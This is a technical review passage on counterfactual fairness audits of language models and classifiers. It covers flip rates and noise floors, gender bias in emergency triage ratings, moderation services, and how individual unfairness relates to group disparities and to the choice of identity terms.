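Suppose the swap raises the probability of a yes from 0.5 to 0.6. The floors for the two texts are 0.50 and 0.48, which average 0.49. The effect adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the expected flip rate is 0.50. A ten-point advantage for one group therefore raises the flip rate by only one point. An auditor would need about 10,000 such pairs before a rise from 49% to 50% exceeded two standard errors, even if the floor were known exactly.

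Measuring the floor on the originals alone takes fewer runs but can mislead. In this example that floor is 0.50, so the flip rate doesn't exceed it. If the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the floor for the original is 0.48 and the expected flip rate is 0.46. Repeated decisions on the original would then be expected to differ from each other more often than from decisions on the copy, despite a ten-point effect. The comparison works much better when the original decision is certain. If the probability rises from 0 to 0.1, the floor is 0 and the expected flip rate is 0.1, the full size of the effect. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that identity terms don't affect a model's decisions, especially in borderline cases.

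### Testing the direction

The flip rate counts changes from no to yes and changes from yes to no together. Counting them separately makes the test far more sensitive. When the probability of a yes rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 30% of pairs flip to yes ($0.5 \times 0.6$) and 20% flip to no ($0.5 \times 0.4$). The difference of ten percentage points equals the rise in probability.

McNemar's test uses this difference. It ignores the pairs that agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Of 200 pairs in the example, about 60 would flip one way and 40 the other, a difference of two standard errors. That is about as much evidence as 10,000 pairs gave when the auditor only counted flips. The test needs only one run of each version and no separate estimate of the floor, because random flips are equally likely to go either way.

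The test misses effects that cancel out across cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases. When swapping the identity terms raised the probability by 0.10 in every case, the test detected the effect in 94% of simulations. When the swap raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the test gave a positive result in only 5%, about what chance would produce. The flip rate was nearly the same in both, at 12.2% and 11.7%. To find opposing effects, an auditor has to run each version of each case many times and estimate the probability for each version.

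Individual unfairness (IU) captures opposing effects, but it also includes noise if the auditor estimates a score by counting yes answers. Suppose the true probability of a yes is 0.5 for both versions of a text and the auditor runs each version ten times. The correct IU is zero, but chance alone produces an average absolute difference of about 0.18, or an IU of 18 points.

Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids sampling noise, because the model calculates a probability for every candidate token before it samples one. If the model must answer "Yes" or "No", the probability of "Yes" can serve as the score, and one run of each version gives 0.50 and 0.60. This is a strong reason to compute IU on probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do. However, some services return only the text of the answer. Also, if a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its final "Yes" depends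 on that partly random reasoning, so the score is noisy again.

Auditors can also lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this on four models running on their own computer, and the floor fell to zero for three of them and from 23.8% to 2.7% for Phi-3 Mini. A model accessed through an online service still gave different answers to the same input in 2.3% of comparisons. The probabilities can vary slightly on a shared server, because the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on which other requests it is processing.

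An audit at temperature zero tests a different decision rule from the one a system follows when it samples its answers. At temperature zero, an identity-term swap that moves the probability of a yes from 0.49 to 0.51 always flips the decision, while one that moves it from 0.55 to 0.95 never does. If a hospital's system samples its answers, the auditor should test it that way. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate for each kind of decision beside the floors of both versions, and testing the direction of the change separately.

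### Gender in emergency triage

Young and Matthews tested five models on 9,346 pairs of case descriptions. The descriptions combine real data, such as age, vital signs and the main complaint, with invented first names, because the hospital records contain none. All five models ran at temperature zero on remote servers. They rated urgency on a five-level scale, where 1 is the most urgent, and matched the level that the hospital's staff had assigned in only 35% to 44% of cases.

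A flip here is any change of level between the female and male versions. The ratio in the table is the number of flips in which the woman is rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the man is. The net difference is the first number minus the second, as a share of all pairs, and can be calculated from the flip rate and the ratio. A positive value means that women fare worse.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio (95% interval) | Net difference | Flip rate, blind prompt |
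|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | +0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | +1.7 points | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | +4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates of up to 5% to chance, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. To check the threshold, they gave Gemini 500 descriptions twice. The ratings differed in two of the 499 valid pairs (0.4%). This supports the conclusion for Gemini, although the check used a different online provider from the main test. They did not repeat the check for the other four models, and the rate at which ratings change on identical text differs greatly between models.

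The last column offers a rough substitute. The blind prompt leaves out the patient's name, age and gender and replaces gendered pronouns with "they". The two descriptions in a pair should then be identical, so any flip must be noise. Gemini's blind flip rate of 0.5% agrees well with the repeat test. DeepSeek's is 11.9%, almost the same as its 12.0% with gender included, and Mistral's and Nemotron's blind rates are higher than their rates with gender included. For these three models, the flip rate alone is weak evidence that gender matters. The substitute is rough because removing the patient's age may turn clear cases into borderline ones and so add noise.

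When the prompt included gender, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Under the blind prompt, the ratio was 1.00. The 4.4-point bias disappeared while the flip rate hardly changed, as expected from the equation.

The ratio also has a weakness. Random flips fall on both sides about equally, which pulls the ratio towards 1 but leaves the net difference unchanged on average. Nemotron's net difference in favour of women is about as large as Gemini's against them, but Young and Matthews describe Nemotron's bias as small because its ratio is 0.92. That ratio is closer to 1 than Gemini's because Nemotron flips so often.

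The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 of these pairs and the man as less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio between these two counts was 4.8. Gemini's bias grew with age, from a ratio of 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. Research on human care for heart attacks has found the largest disadvantage among younger women, so an auditor who looked only for known human patterns would have missed this pattern.

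### Names, gender words and instructions

The main test changed the first name and the gender word together, so Young and Matthews also changed each one separately for two models. In the name-only test, they replaced the name with another associated with the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah" for "Keisha".

| What changes | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: ratio |
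|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender word | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender word only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

For DeepSeek, changing only the gender word produces a net difference of about 2.4 points, a little over half the effect of changing the word and the name together. Exchanging one woman's name for another's, or one man's for another's, has no effect in a clear direction. The rest of the combined effect may arise because a matching name strengthens the signal of gender, whereas changing only the word creates patients such as a man called Keisha, for whom that signal may be weaker.

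Oddly, changing one detail caused more flips in Gemini's predictions than changing two. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender word stabilise the prediction, and that the bias emerges only from their combination. But they ran Gemini's separate tests through a different provider from the main test. If the two providers' versions of the model rate some cases differently, that would be a simpler explanation, because it would add flips to both separate tests. DeepSeek ran through the same provider throughout. The claim that Gemini and DeepSeek have opposite mechanisms therefore rests mostly on a comparison that the change of provider may have distorted.

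Telling the models to ignore demographics had unexpected effects. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but its flip rate stayed at 11.7%. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%. Young and Matthews interpret this rise as greater sensitivity to gender, but Mistral's flips were split almost evenly (a ratio of 1.05), so greater instability could equally explain it. The instruction seems to have created a directional bias in GPT-4.1-Nano, which had barely any before. Its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1% with a ratio of 0.80, a net difference of about four points in favour of women.

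Asking the models to reason step by step made their ratings less accurate in all five cases. It raised DeepSeek's flip rate to 57.5% and roughly doubled its net bias against women, to 8.6 points. Gemini's flip rate stayed at 11.6%, but only because the model now placed 93% of patients at the most urgent level.

### Good calibration beside a directional bias

Young and Matthews also checked calibration. For each urgency level that a model assigned, they compared the shares of women and men whom the hospital had admitted, transferred or recorded as dying in the emergency department. They defined the calibration gap as the largest difference across levels and set a limit of 3 percentage points in advance. All five models had gaps below this limit, ranging from 1.3 to 2.6 points.

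DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women, but an auditor who checked only calibration would have missed it, because DeepSeek tied with Gemini for the smallest calibration gap. Of the patients DeepSeek placed at level 2, for example, 58% of the women and 57% of the men had one of these outcomes.

An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model places 1,000 women at level 3 but would have placed 100 of them at level 2 had they been men. If the hospital admits 58% of those 100 women and 43% of the other 900, it admits 44.5% of the whole group. The misplaced women raise the admission rate by only 1.5 points because they are few and their risk is not very different from the other patients'. A swap test compares two ratings of the same patient, so the rest of the group cannot dilute the result.

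These results don't establish harm to patients. The models were given only a short text and couldn't observe the patient's appearance, breathing or behaviour, and no hospital acted on their ratings. A changed rating also doesn't show which of the two ratings was right.

### Employees and job applicants

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested models that grade the work of call-centre employees. All three researchers worked at Observe.AI, a company in that business, and used 3,000 real transcripts that they could not publish. Eighteen language models answered yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. They also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 and wrote feedback for the employee, with scores for praise and for needed improvement.

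The researchers varied 13 features of the transcripts, four of which concern identity (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability). Others add background information, such as the employee's past ratings or notes from earlier coaching, and the rest change the style of speech, for example by making the employee more polite. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked that each altered transcript kept its meaning.

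The flip rate, averaged over all features, ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% depending on the model. Larger models tended to change their answers less, but the most accurate models were not always the most consistent. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly.

On average across the models, changing the employee's gender flipped 6.8% of answers. Changing only the name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0%, and adding linguistic cues, such as a few Spanish words for a Hispanic employee, raised this to 9.7%. The cues also raised the average change in the confidence score from 4.7 to 10.3 points. The cues may convey ethnicity more strongly than a name does, but they also add words to the transcript, and a model might react to any added words.

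Notes from earlier coaching changed the written feedback's score for praise by 18.5 points on average, compared with less than 3 points for gender. This probably matters to employees, since an old criticism could influence the grading of a new call, but it isn't identity bias. Similarly, a model that rates a more polite employee higher on a question about courtesy may be grading correctly. The overall range of 5.4% to 13.0% includes all these effects.

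The figure for gender may partly reflect ethnicity, because one of the published examples changes "Michael" to "Priya", which alters both. All the rates also lie within the range of floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues found in other models on a different task. The figures show that grades depend on details that shouldn't matter, but they don't show which employees are disadvantaged, because neither the flip rate nor the average score change is signed.

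The hiring test by Gao and colleagues, in which fourteen models made yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of job applicants, is large enough to detect a small net preference for one group's names. If a model's decision flips at random on 10% of the pairs, or about 2,400, two standard errors of the difference between the number of flips in each direction come to about 98 pairs, or 0.4% of the total. A net preference of half a percentage point would therefore be detectable, although the flip rate would barely change. The true margin is somewhat wider because pairs that reuse the same names aren't fully independent.

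### Commercial moderation services

Most of these difficulties do not arise with moderation services that return a numerical score. *Lost in Moderation* audits five such services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language service and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The auditors ran the swap test in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results.

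They drew up 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group. They applied these to template sentences published by Dixon and colleagues, which gave 25,738 pairs of texts, and to HateXplain, a collection of labelled online posts, which gave 9,190. For each pair of texts, they subtracted the score of the marginalised version from that of the dominant version. A negative gap means that the service scored the text as more hateful when it named the marginalised group.

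Most gaps were negative, and many were small. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people had the strongest negative gap, which appeared in every service and both kinds of text. The average was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Black people and women had small negative gaps. Terms for Latinos usually scored slightly lower than "white", so that gap was positive. Amazon's service had the largest negative gaps, for terms for Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. The auditors couldn't draw conclusions about disability because the templates didn't cover it and the posts rarely mentioned it.

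Positive and negative gaps can cancel out in these averages, so an average near zero for Latinos is compatible with a high IU. The gaps varied more across the real posts than across the templates, as expected if a term's effect depends on the words around it.

The gaps were generally larger in harmless text than in hateful text. Amazon's gaps for Muslims and Jews disappeared in hateful text. The auditors point out that scores cannot exceed 1, so an identity term can add little when the rest of the sentence already scores close to 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues saw the same pattern with the names of celebrities. An average over both kinds of text would therefore depend on the proportion of each. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech, which left few harmless ones to test.

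A negative gap makes the service more likely to wrongly flag harmless text that mentions a group, but also more likely to catch abuse of that group.

On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, Google's moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, although half of them were harmless. It also wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, so the auditors expected the swap test to show a large gap for Muslim terms, but it didn't. They suspect that the service reacts to other words in those texts, such as "Islam", which their pairs didn't exchange. If so, most of the difference between groups is a context effect, which the swap test doesn't measure.

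The audit also found that the services miss much hate speech that contains no slurs or names of groups. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. A swap test can't detect these errors because the texts have no identity term to swap.

### What testing from outside can establish

An outside auditor can run this test with an ordinary account, without access to the system's code or training data. If two texts differ only in their identity terms and the same difference in output recurs over enough repeated runs, the swapped terms must have caused it.

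To investigate false alarms, the moderation audit used SHAP, a method that masks words and estimates how much each contributed to a score. Of the 50 groups of words that contributed most to the false alarms of Google's service, 26 were identity terms. The auditor can't observe how the system came to respond to these terms. The cause could be the training data, the raters' labels or a later adjustment by the company.

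A product can also behave differently from the model it is built on. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models without the medical guidelines, filters and order checks that a hospital would probably add. The moderation audit measured scores without information on where customers set their thresholds or whether a person reviews flagged comments. Jigsaw, for instance, advises customers against removing comments automatically.

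A negative result applies only to the signals that the auditor changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues state the patient's race, sex and insurance in a single line, whereas real records reveal these attributes through names, postcodes and a doctor's phrasing. A model's predictions might stay the same when the explicit line changes but still shift with the indirect clues.

Each result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Three of the five moderation providers didn't disclose the date of the model behind their service, and a company can replace a model while keeping its name, so the scores from 2024 are not a reliable guide to what the services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft return now. Perspective is still running, but once it closes at the end of 2026, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat the test on it.

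## Comparisons across models: does the measure track group disparities?

A developer can compute individual unfairness (IU) without labels, but in theory a model with a low average IU can still have large group disparities, and one with a high average IU can have small ones. In the triage audit, for example, DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women but one of the smallest calibration gaps. In published comparisons of classifiers, group differences in false positive rates sometimes fall along with average IU, while differences in false negative rates more often rise as it falls.

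### When training lowers average IU

Augmentation cut BERT's average IU for race on Civil Comments from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the group disparities reported by Wang and colleagues increased. The false positive disparity rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the false negative disparity from 10.04 to 18.45.

They made the same comparison for BERT and RoBERTa, trained on one identity category or on all three, and on both samples of comments. That gives eight comparisons per category, and average IU fell in every one. The table shows how often each disparity rose.

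| Category | False positive disparity rose | False negative disparity rose |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Gender | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Religion | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The eight increases for race are hard to attribute to chance, although all the comments come from one platform. A likely explanation is that the swap effect and the context effect had opposite signs in the ordinary models and nearly cancelled. Augmentation then removed most of the swap effect and left the context effect. For religion, the two effects may have had the same sign, so removing one narrowed the gap.

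Garg and colleagues found a trade-off between the two kinds of error. To compute the true negative gap, they measure the share of harmless comments that the model passes for each identity term, then average the difference over all pairs of terms. This equals the gap in false positive rates. They compute the true positive gap the same way, using the share of toxic comments that the model catches. They average each figure over ten trained networks.

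| Training method | Token fairness gap, non-toxic comments | True negative gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong logit pairing (λ = 5) reduced the true negative gap from 0.084 to 0.041 but widened the true positive gap from 0.082 to 0.112. The wider gap probably comes from comments that are toxic only because of the group they name. A model that ignores identity terms misses these comments, and some groups receive more of them than others. The weakest setting halved the token fairness gap and slightly narrowed both group gaps.

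Chen and colleagues studied comments about women and men from the Civil Comments platform and kept the sign of each difference. In the next table, a positive group gap means BERT flags comments about women more often than comments about men, and a positive swap gap means it flags the female version of a comment more often than the male version. The figures are percentage points, averaged over five training runs. Oversampling repeats comments from underrepresented groups, while undersampling removes comments from overrepresented groups.

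| Training method | Group gap | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 |
| Augmentation | −3.02 | +0.25 |
| Oversampling | −1.21 | +1.33 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | −1.90 | +0.11 |

The two measures gave opposite results for the ordinary model, which flagged comments about women less often but was more likely to flag a comment when its identity terms were changed from male to female. The context effect must therefore have been about −3.7 points. Augmentation removed most of the swap gap but barely changed the group gap.

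Oversampling more than halved the group gap but increased the swap gap by half. Because the two gaps have opposite signs, the increase in the swap gap accounts for about 0.4 points of the 1.6-point drop in the group gap. A developer who looked only at the group gap would have counted oversampling as an improvement. Combining undersampling with augmentation reduced both gaps.

A second experiment by Chen and colleagues isolates the context effect. They trained a simple model to predict people's occupations from online biographies by weighting individual words, then set the weights of all gendered words to zero. The swap gap vanished for every occupation, but the group gap remained for most.

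A method can also reduce the group difference while barely changing how often predictions flip within swapped pairs. In the photograph experiments of Jung and colleagues, a method called LASSI cut the largest difference in equalized odds from 47 to 32 points, but the flip rate fell only from 10.3% to 9.7%. Accuracy dropped by more than four points.

### Rank correlations for the BERT models

A rank correlation measures whether models with a lower average IU also tend to have smaller group disparities. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations below are calculated from Wang and colleagues' published table. They cover the seven versions of BERT tested for race on Civil Comments, one trained normally and six with a debiasing method. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the lowest value.

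| BERT version | Average IU | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | Accuracy disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.17 (3) | 0.50 (2) | 10.04 (2) | 2.05 (3) |
| Balanced groups | 3.79 (5) | 0.25 (1) | 10.46 (3) | 3.10 (7) |
| Balanced groups and labels | 4.43 (7) | 2.42 (5) | 10.63 (4) | 1.80 (2) |
| Augmentation | 0.50 (1) | 5.88 (7) | 18.45 (7) | 2.35 (5) |
| Dropout | 3.43 (4) | 0.78 (3) | 10.82 (5) | 2.25 (4) |
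| Attention entropy | 2.95 (2) | 0.99 (4) | 11.71 (6) | 2.60 (6) |
| Causal debiasing | 3.83 (6) | 3.90 (6) | 7.98 (1) | 0.00 (1) |

For $n$ models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. For IU and the false positive disparity, the squared differences, from top to bottom, are 1, 16, 4, 36, 1, 4 and 0. They add up to 62, so

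$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 62}{7 \times 48} = -0.11.$$

The squared differences add up to 92 for the false negative disparity and 86 for the accuracy disparity, which gives correlations of −0.64 and −0.54.

Seven models are too few to settle whether the measure tracks group disparities. With seven, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction before chance would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Removing a single model can also change a correlation substantially. Without the augmented model, the correlation with the false positive disparity changes from −0.11 to 0.43. On the Jigsaw sample, the three correlations for the same seven training methods are −0.68, 0.11 and −0.11, in the same order as before.

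The next table repeats the calculation on Civil Comments for the other categories and for RoBERTa.

| Model and category | False positive disparity | False negative disparity | Accuracy disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, race | −0.11 | −0.64 | −0.54 |
| BERT, gender | −0.50 | 0.07 | −0.29 |
| BERT, religion | 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| RoBERTa, race | −0.79 | −0.71 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa, gender | 0.11 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
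| RoBERTa, religion | 0.31 | −0.77 | −0.36 |

Only one of the 18 correlations reaches the threshold, which is about what chance would produce if IU and the disparities were unrelated. The false positive column averages close to zero. In the false negative column, five of the six values are negative and the average is −0.41. This weakly supports the trade-off that Garg and colleagues found. Across the six training methods in their table, the token fairness gap has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true negative gap and −0.83 with the true positive gap. Three of those methods are settings of the same method, so they are not independent evidence.

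### Comparing different language models

The pattern is clearer when the models differ more. The table shows the religion results on Civil Comments for the five language models with no remedy applied, ordered by average IU.

| Model | Average IU | False positive disparity | False negative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.27 | 5.77 | 30.90 |
| RoBERTa | 1.55 | 6.59 | 31.64 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 3.32 | 21.07 | 5.17 |
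| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.83 | 36.81 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 4.74 | 42.05 | 3.02 |

Average IU ranks the models in the same order as the false positive disparity (a rank correlation of 1), but its correlation with the false negative disparity is −0.8. On Jigsaw, the correlations are 0.9 and −0.7. Someone choosing a classifier by average IU would pick BERT, which has the smallest false positive disparity for religion but one of the two largest false negative disparities.

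The three prompted models probably flag many more comments than the two trained ones. A model that flags many comments produces many false positives, which can fall unevenly on different groups, and misses little abuse, so its false negative rates can differ less between groups. If the prompted models do flag more, the perfect correlation partly reflects how readily each model flags a comment. It also doesn't hold for the other categories. The correlation between average IU and the false positive disparity is −0.4 for race and zero for gender.

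The same explanation fits the results when Wang and colleagues told the prompted models not to rely on stereotypes. Average IU fell in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and category, and the false positive disparity fell in 15 of them, but the false negative disparity rose in 11. For Llama and race on Jigsaw, accuracy rose from 54% to 77% as the false positive disparity fell from 10.91 to 2.87 points. The instruction seems to have made the model flag fewer texts, which would reduce false positives for both groups and so the difference between them.

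### Which measure is more stable

Developers usually choose between models using a validation set and hope the choice holds for new data. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does, with validation sets of 500 comments for race and for gender and 200 for religion. Ranking models by average IU on these comments predicted their order on the test set well, and it was the best method they tried for picking the model with the lowest test IU. Group disparities on the validation set predicted those on the test set no better than chance.

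Sampling error explains much of the difference. IU compares each comment with its own copies, so it doesn't matter much that some comments are harder to classify than others. A group disparity compares different comments, and the false negative rate uses only the toxic ones. Suppose a validation set has 250 comments about each of two groups, 75 of them toxic, and a model misses half of the toxic ones. The standard error of the difference between the groups' false negative rates is then

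$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{75}} \approx 0.08,$$

or 8 points. Apart from the augmented model, all the BERT versions in the ranking have false negative disparities for race between 8 and 12 points. A validation set of this size could hardly put them in the right order. Testing every model on the same comments helps, because some of the error is then common to all of them, but small differences are still unreliable.

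Even with 2,000 test comments about each racial group, the standard error of the accuracy disparity is about 1.3 points. The seven accuracy disparities in the ranking range from 0 to 3.1 points.

Results also vary when a model is retrained. In a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues, ordinary BERT had a false positive disparity of 1.04 points for race instead of 0.50, which would have moved it from second to fourth in the ranking. Its average IU was 3.64 instead of 3.17. The validation test used the same trained models throughout, so it shows that IU is stable on new comments, but not whether it is stable after retraining.

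A noisy group measure weakens any correlation with it. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{IU}} \, R_{\text{group}}},$$

where $R$ is a measure's reliability, the share of its variation between models that reflects real differences. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for IU and 0.2 for the group disparity. The expected correlation is then only 0.34, and with seven models the result could easily be negative. The weak correlations for BERT are therefore poor evidence that the two kinds of unfairness are unrelated. Random noise is a much less convincing explanation for eight increases out of eight, or for the trade-off in networks trained ten times.

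Some group measures also change even when the model stays the same. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained a classifier to predict occupations from biographies and tested it on three versions of the same test data. One was the original, in which, for example, women make up over 90% of the nurses. The other two were balanced by deleting or repeating biographies, so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

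The total difference in true positive rates barely changed (2.35, 2.38 and 2.41), but the results for precision did not hold. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of an occupation that are correct. The gender gap in precision had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in an occupation on the original data, but −0.89 or −0.80 on the balanced data, so the apparent direction of the bias reversed. A study that correlates IU with group disparities could therefore get opposite results from two versions of the same test set.

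### Agreement on shared templates

Group measures and swap measures agree much more closely on template sentences, where every group appears in the same contexts. Bauer and colleagues tested five versions of their Dutch hate speech classifier and seem to have computed all the fairness measures on the same templates.

| Training method | Average token fairness gap | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
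|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Guided rewriting | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Word lists | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Free rewriting | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The rank correlation of the token gap with either group measure is 0.9. With no context effect, group differences can only come from the identity terms, so this agreement is nearly guaranteed. The agreement also depends on averaging over harmless and toxic templates. The gap on toxic templates alone correlates at −0.1 with the equalized odds difference, because the original model had the smallest toxic gap and the largest group difference.

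Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, report both an individual and a group score for text written by a language model. They give the model an opening such as "My friend is a baker, and we", have it write many continuations, and use a second model to score how positive each one is. Changing "baker" to "accountant" made the continuations from GPT-2, an early language model, less positive.

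Huang and colleagues compare two sets of continuations by calculating the difference in the share that scores above a threshold and averaging it over all thresholds. This average is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the Earthmover distance. It was 0.13 between GPT-2's continuations for bakers and those for accountants. If each set contains a single text, the distance is the difference between the two scores, as in the token fairness gap.

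- The *individual score* is the distance between two attribute values, such as two occupations, within one template. Huang and colleagues average it over all pairs of values and all templates.
- The *group score* first pools the continuations for one value over all templates. It is the distance between this pool and the continuations for all values together, averaged over the values.

Pooling can hide differences, because opposite differences in two templates cancel out, but it can't create them. If each of $k$ values appears equally often in every template, then

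$$\text{group score} \le \frac{k-1}{k} \times \text{individual score}.$$

A low individual score guarantees a low group score on shared templates, but not on real texts. Huang and colleagues used two methods to train language models to respond similarly to versions of an opening that differ only in identity terms, and both methods improved the fairness scores. On templates like these, a fall in the individual score also lowers the highest possible group score, so the group results are only partly independent evidence.

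Even on shared templates, measures can disagree for reasons unrelated to context. The 22 measures that Czarnowska and colleagues rewrote in a common notation are versions of three general forms:

- *Pairwise comparison* averages the differences between every two groups.
- *Background comparison* compares each group with a reference, such as the whole dataset or the original text. The token fairness gap belongs here.
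- *Multi-group comparison* combines the values for all groups at once, for example by taking their range or standard deviation.

Each form has a group version and a swap version. A researcher then chooses what to compare, such as a score or an error rate, and how to calculate the difference.

Czarnowska and colleagues tested many of these measures on two sentiment classifiers, using 60 templates for each of seven attributes. Taken together, the measures showed the most bias for disability and the least for nationality, but they gave different results for particular groups. For cisgender people, one classifier's false negative rate clearly differed from the overall rate, while its false positive rate did not differ. Score-based measures also detected differences between male and female names that were too small to change the classifier's decisions.

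Czarnowska and colleagues trace these disagreements mainly to what each measure compares. They recommend reporting at least one measure based on scores and one based on decisions. Average IU uses scores, while Wang and colleagues compute disparities from decisions. Computing the disparities from scores as well would show how much this difference contributes to their weak correlation with average IU.

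Czarnowska and colleagues also warn against measures that add up differences without dividing by the number of groups, because the total tends to grow as researchers add groups. Wang and colleagues calculate their disparities this way. This partly explains why the disparities are so large for religion, which has three groups instead of two.

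## Experiments that change the identity vocabulary

The identity vocabulary determines which texts a test of individual unfairness (IU) includes, which words change and what replaces them. A different vocabulary can therefore give a different average IU for the same classifier. Researchers have seldom varied the vocabulary while keeping everything else fixed, and much of the evidence comes from experiments on removing bias.

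### Four choices behind a list

A tester has to decide which groups to compare, which explicit terms or names stand for each group, and which word replaces which. The scores that Garg and colleagues report for "Some people are [term]" show how much the choice of groups matters. Their ordinary model gave 0.04 for "Christian", 0.28 for "Jewish" and 0.46 for "Muslim". The sentence about Christians therefore has an IU of 0.24 when compared only with the sentence about Jews, 0.42 when compared only with the one about Muslims, and 0.33 when compared with both.

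The rule for which terms replace which can matter as much. The average difference between the three religious sentences is 0.28. If the tester adds "gay" (0.98) and "straight" (0.02) and swaps every term with every other, as Garg and colleagues do, the average over the ten pairs rises to 0.47.

Most groups also have several names. Czarnowska and colleagues list twelve terms for "many genders", one of their eight gender groups. The terms include "bigender" and also "hermaphrodite", a word many people now find offensive. If "hermaphrodite" changes a classifier's prediction, the reason may be that the word is insulting, not that it refers to this group.

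A tester picks one word for each group to compare all the groups in one sentence. The five gender groups that Czarnowska and colleagues give as examples allow 1,944 combinations of words, so they draw 100 at random when there are too many to test. Averaging the results over combinations makes the score depend less on any single word, but the average doesn't show how much the results vary between combinations.

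### Words that the model did not train on

Garg and colleagues took their identity terms from Dixon and colleagues. They used 35 in training and held out 15, consisting of 12 randomly chosen single words and three two-word phrases. The table gives the token fairness gap for each set.

| Training method | Non-toxic comments: training terms | Held-out terms | Toxic comments: training terms | Held-out terms |
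|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.057 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.051 |

The ordinary model was not trained to ignore either list, yet its gap is lower on the held-out terms than on the training terms, by 35% in non-toxic comments and 71% in toxic ones. The model seems more sensitive to identity in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones when tested with the training terms, but less sensitive when tested with the held-out terms. The comments differ as well as the words, because those that contain "Christian" are not the same as those that contain "gay", but this is usually true when a tester changes the list.

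The remedies work almost exclusively for the identity terms used in training. Logit pairing with λ = 5 reduces the gap in non-toxic comments by 99% on the training terms but by 16% on the held-out terms. Blindness reduces it by 100% and 1%, respectively.

The network's word vectors may explain why. After training with λ = 5, the average cosine similarity between the identity terms' vectors was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary model (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The penalty made the listed terms nearly interchangeable, but it never applied to words outside the list.

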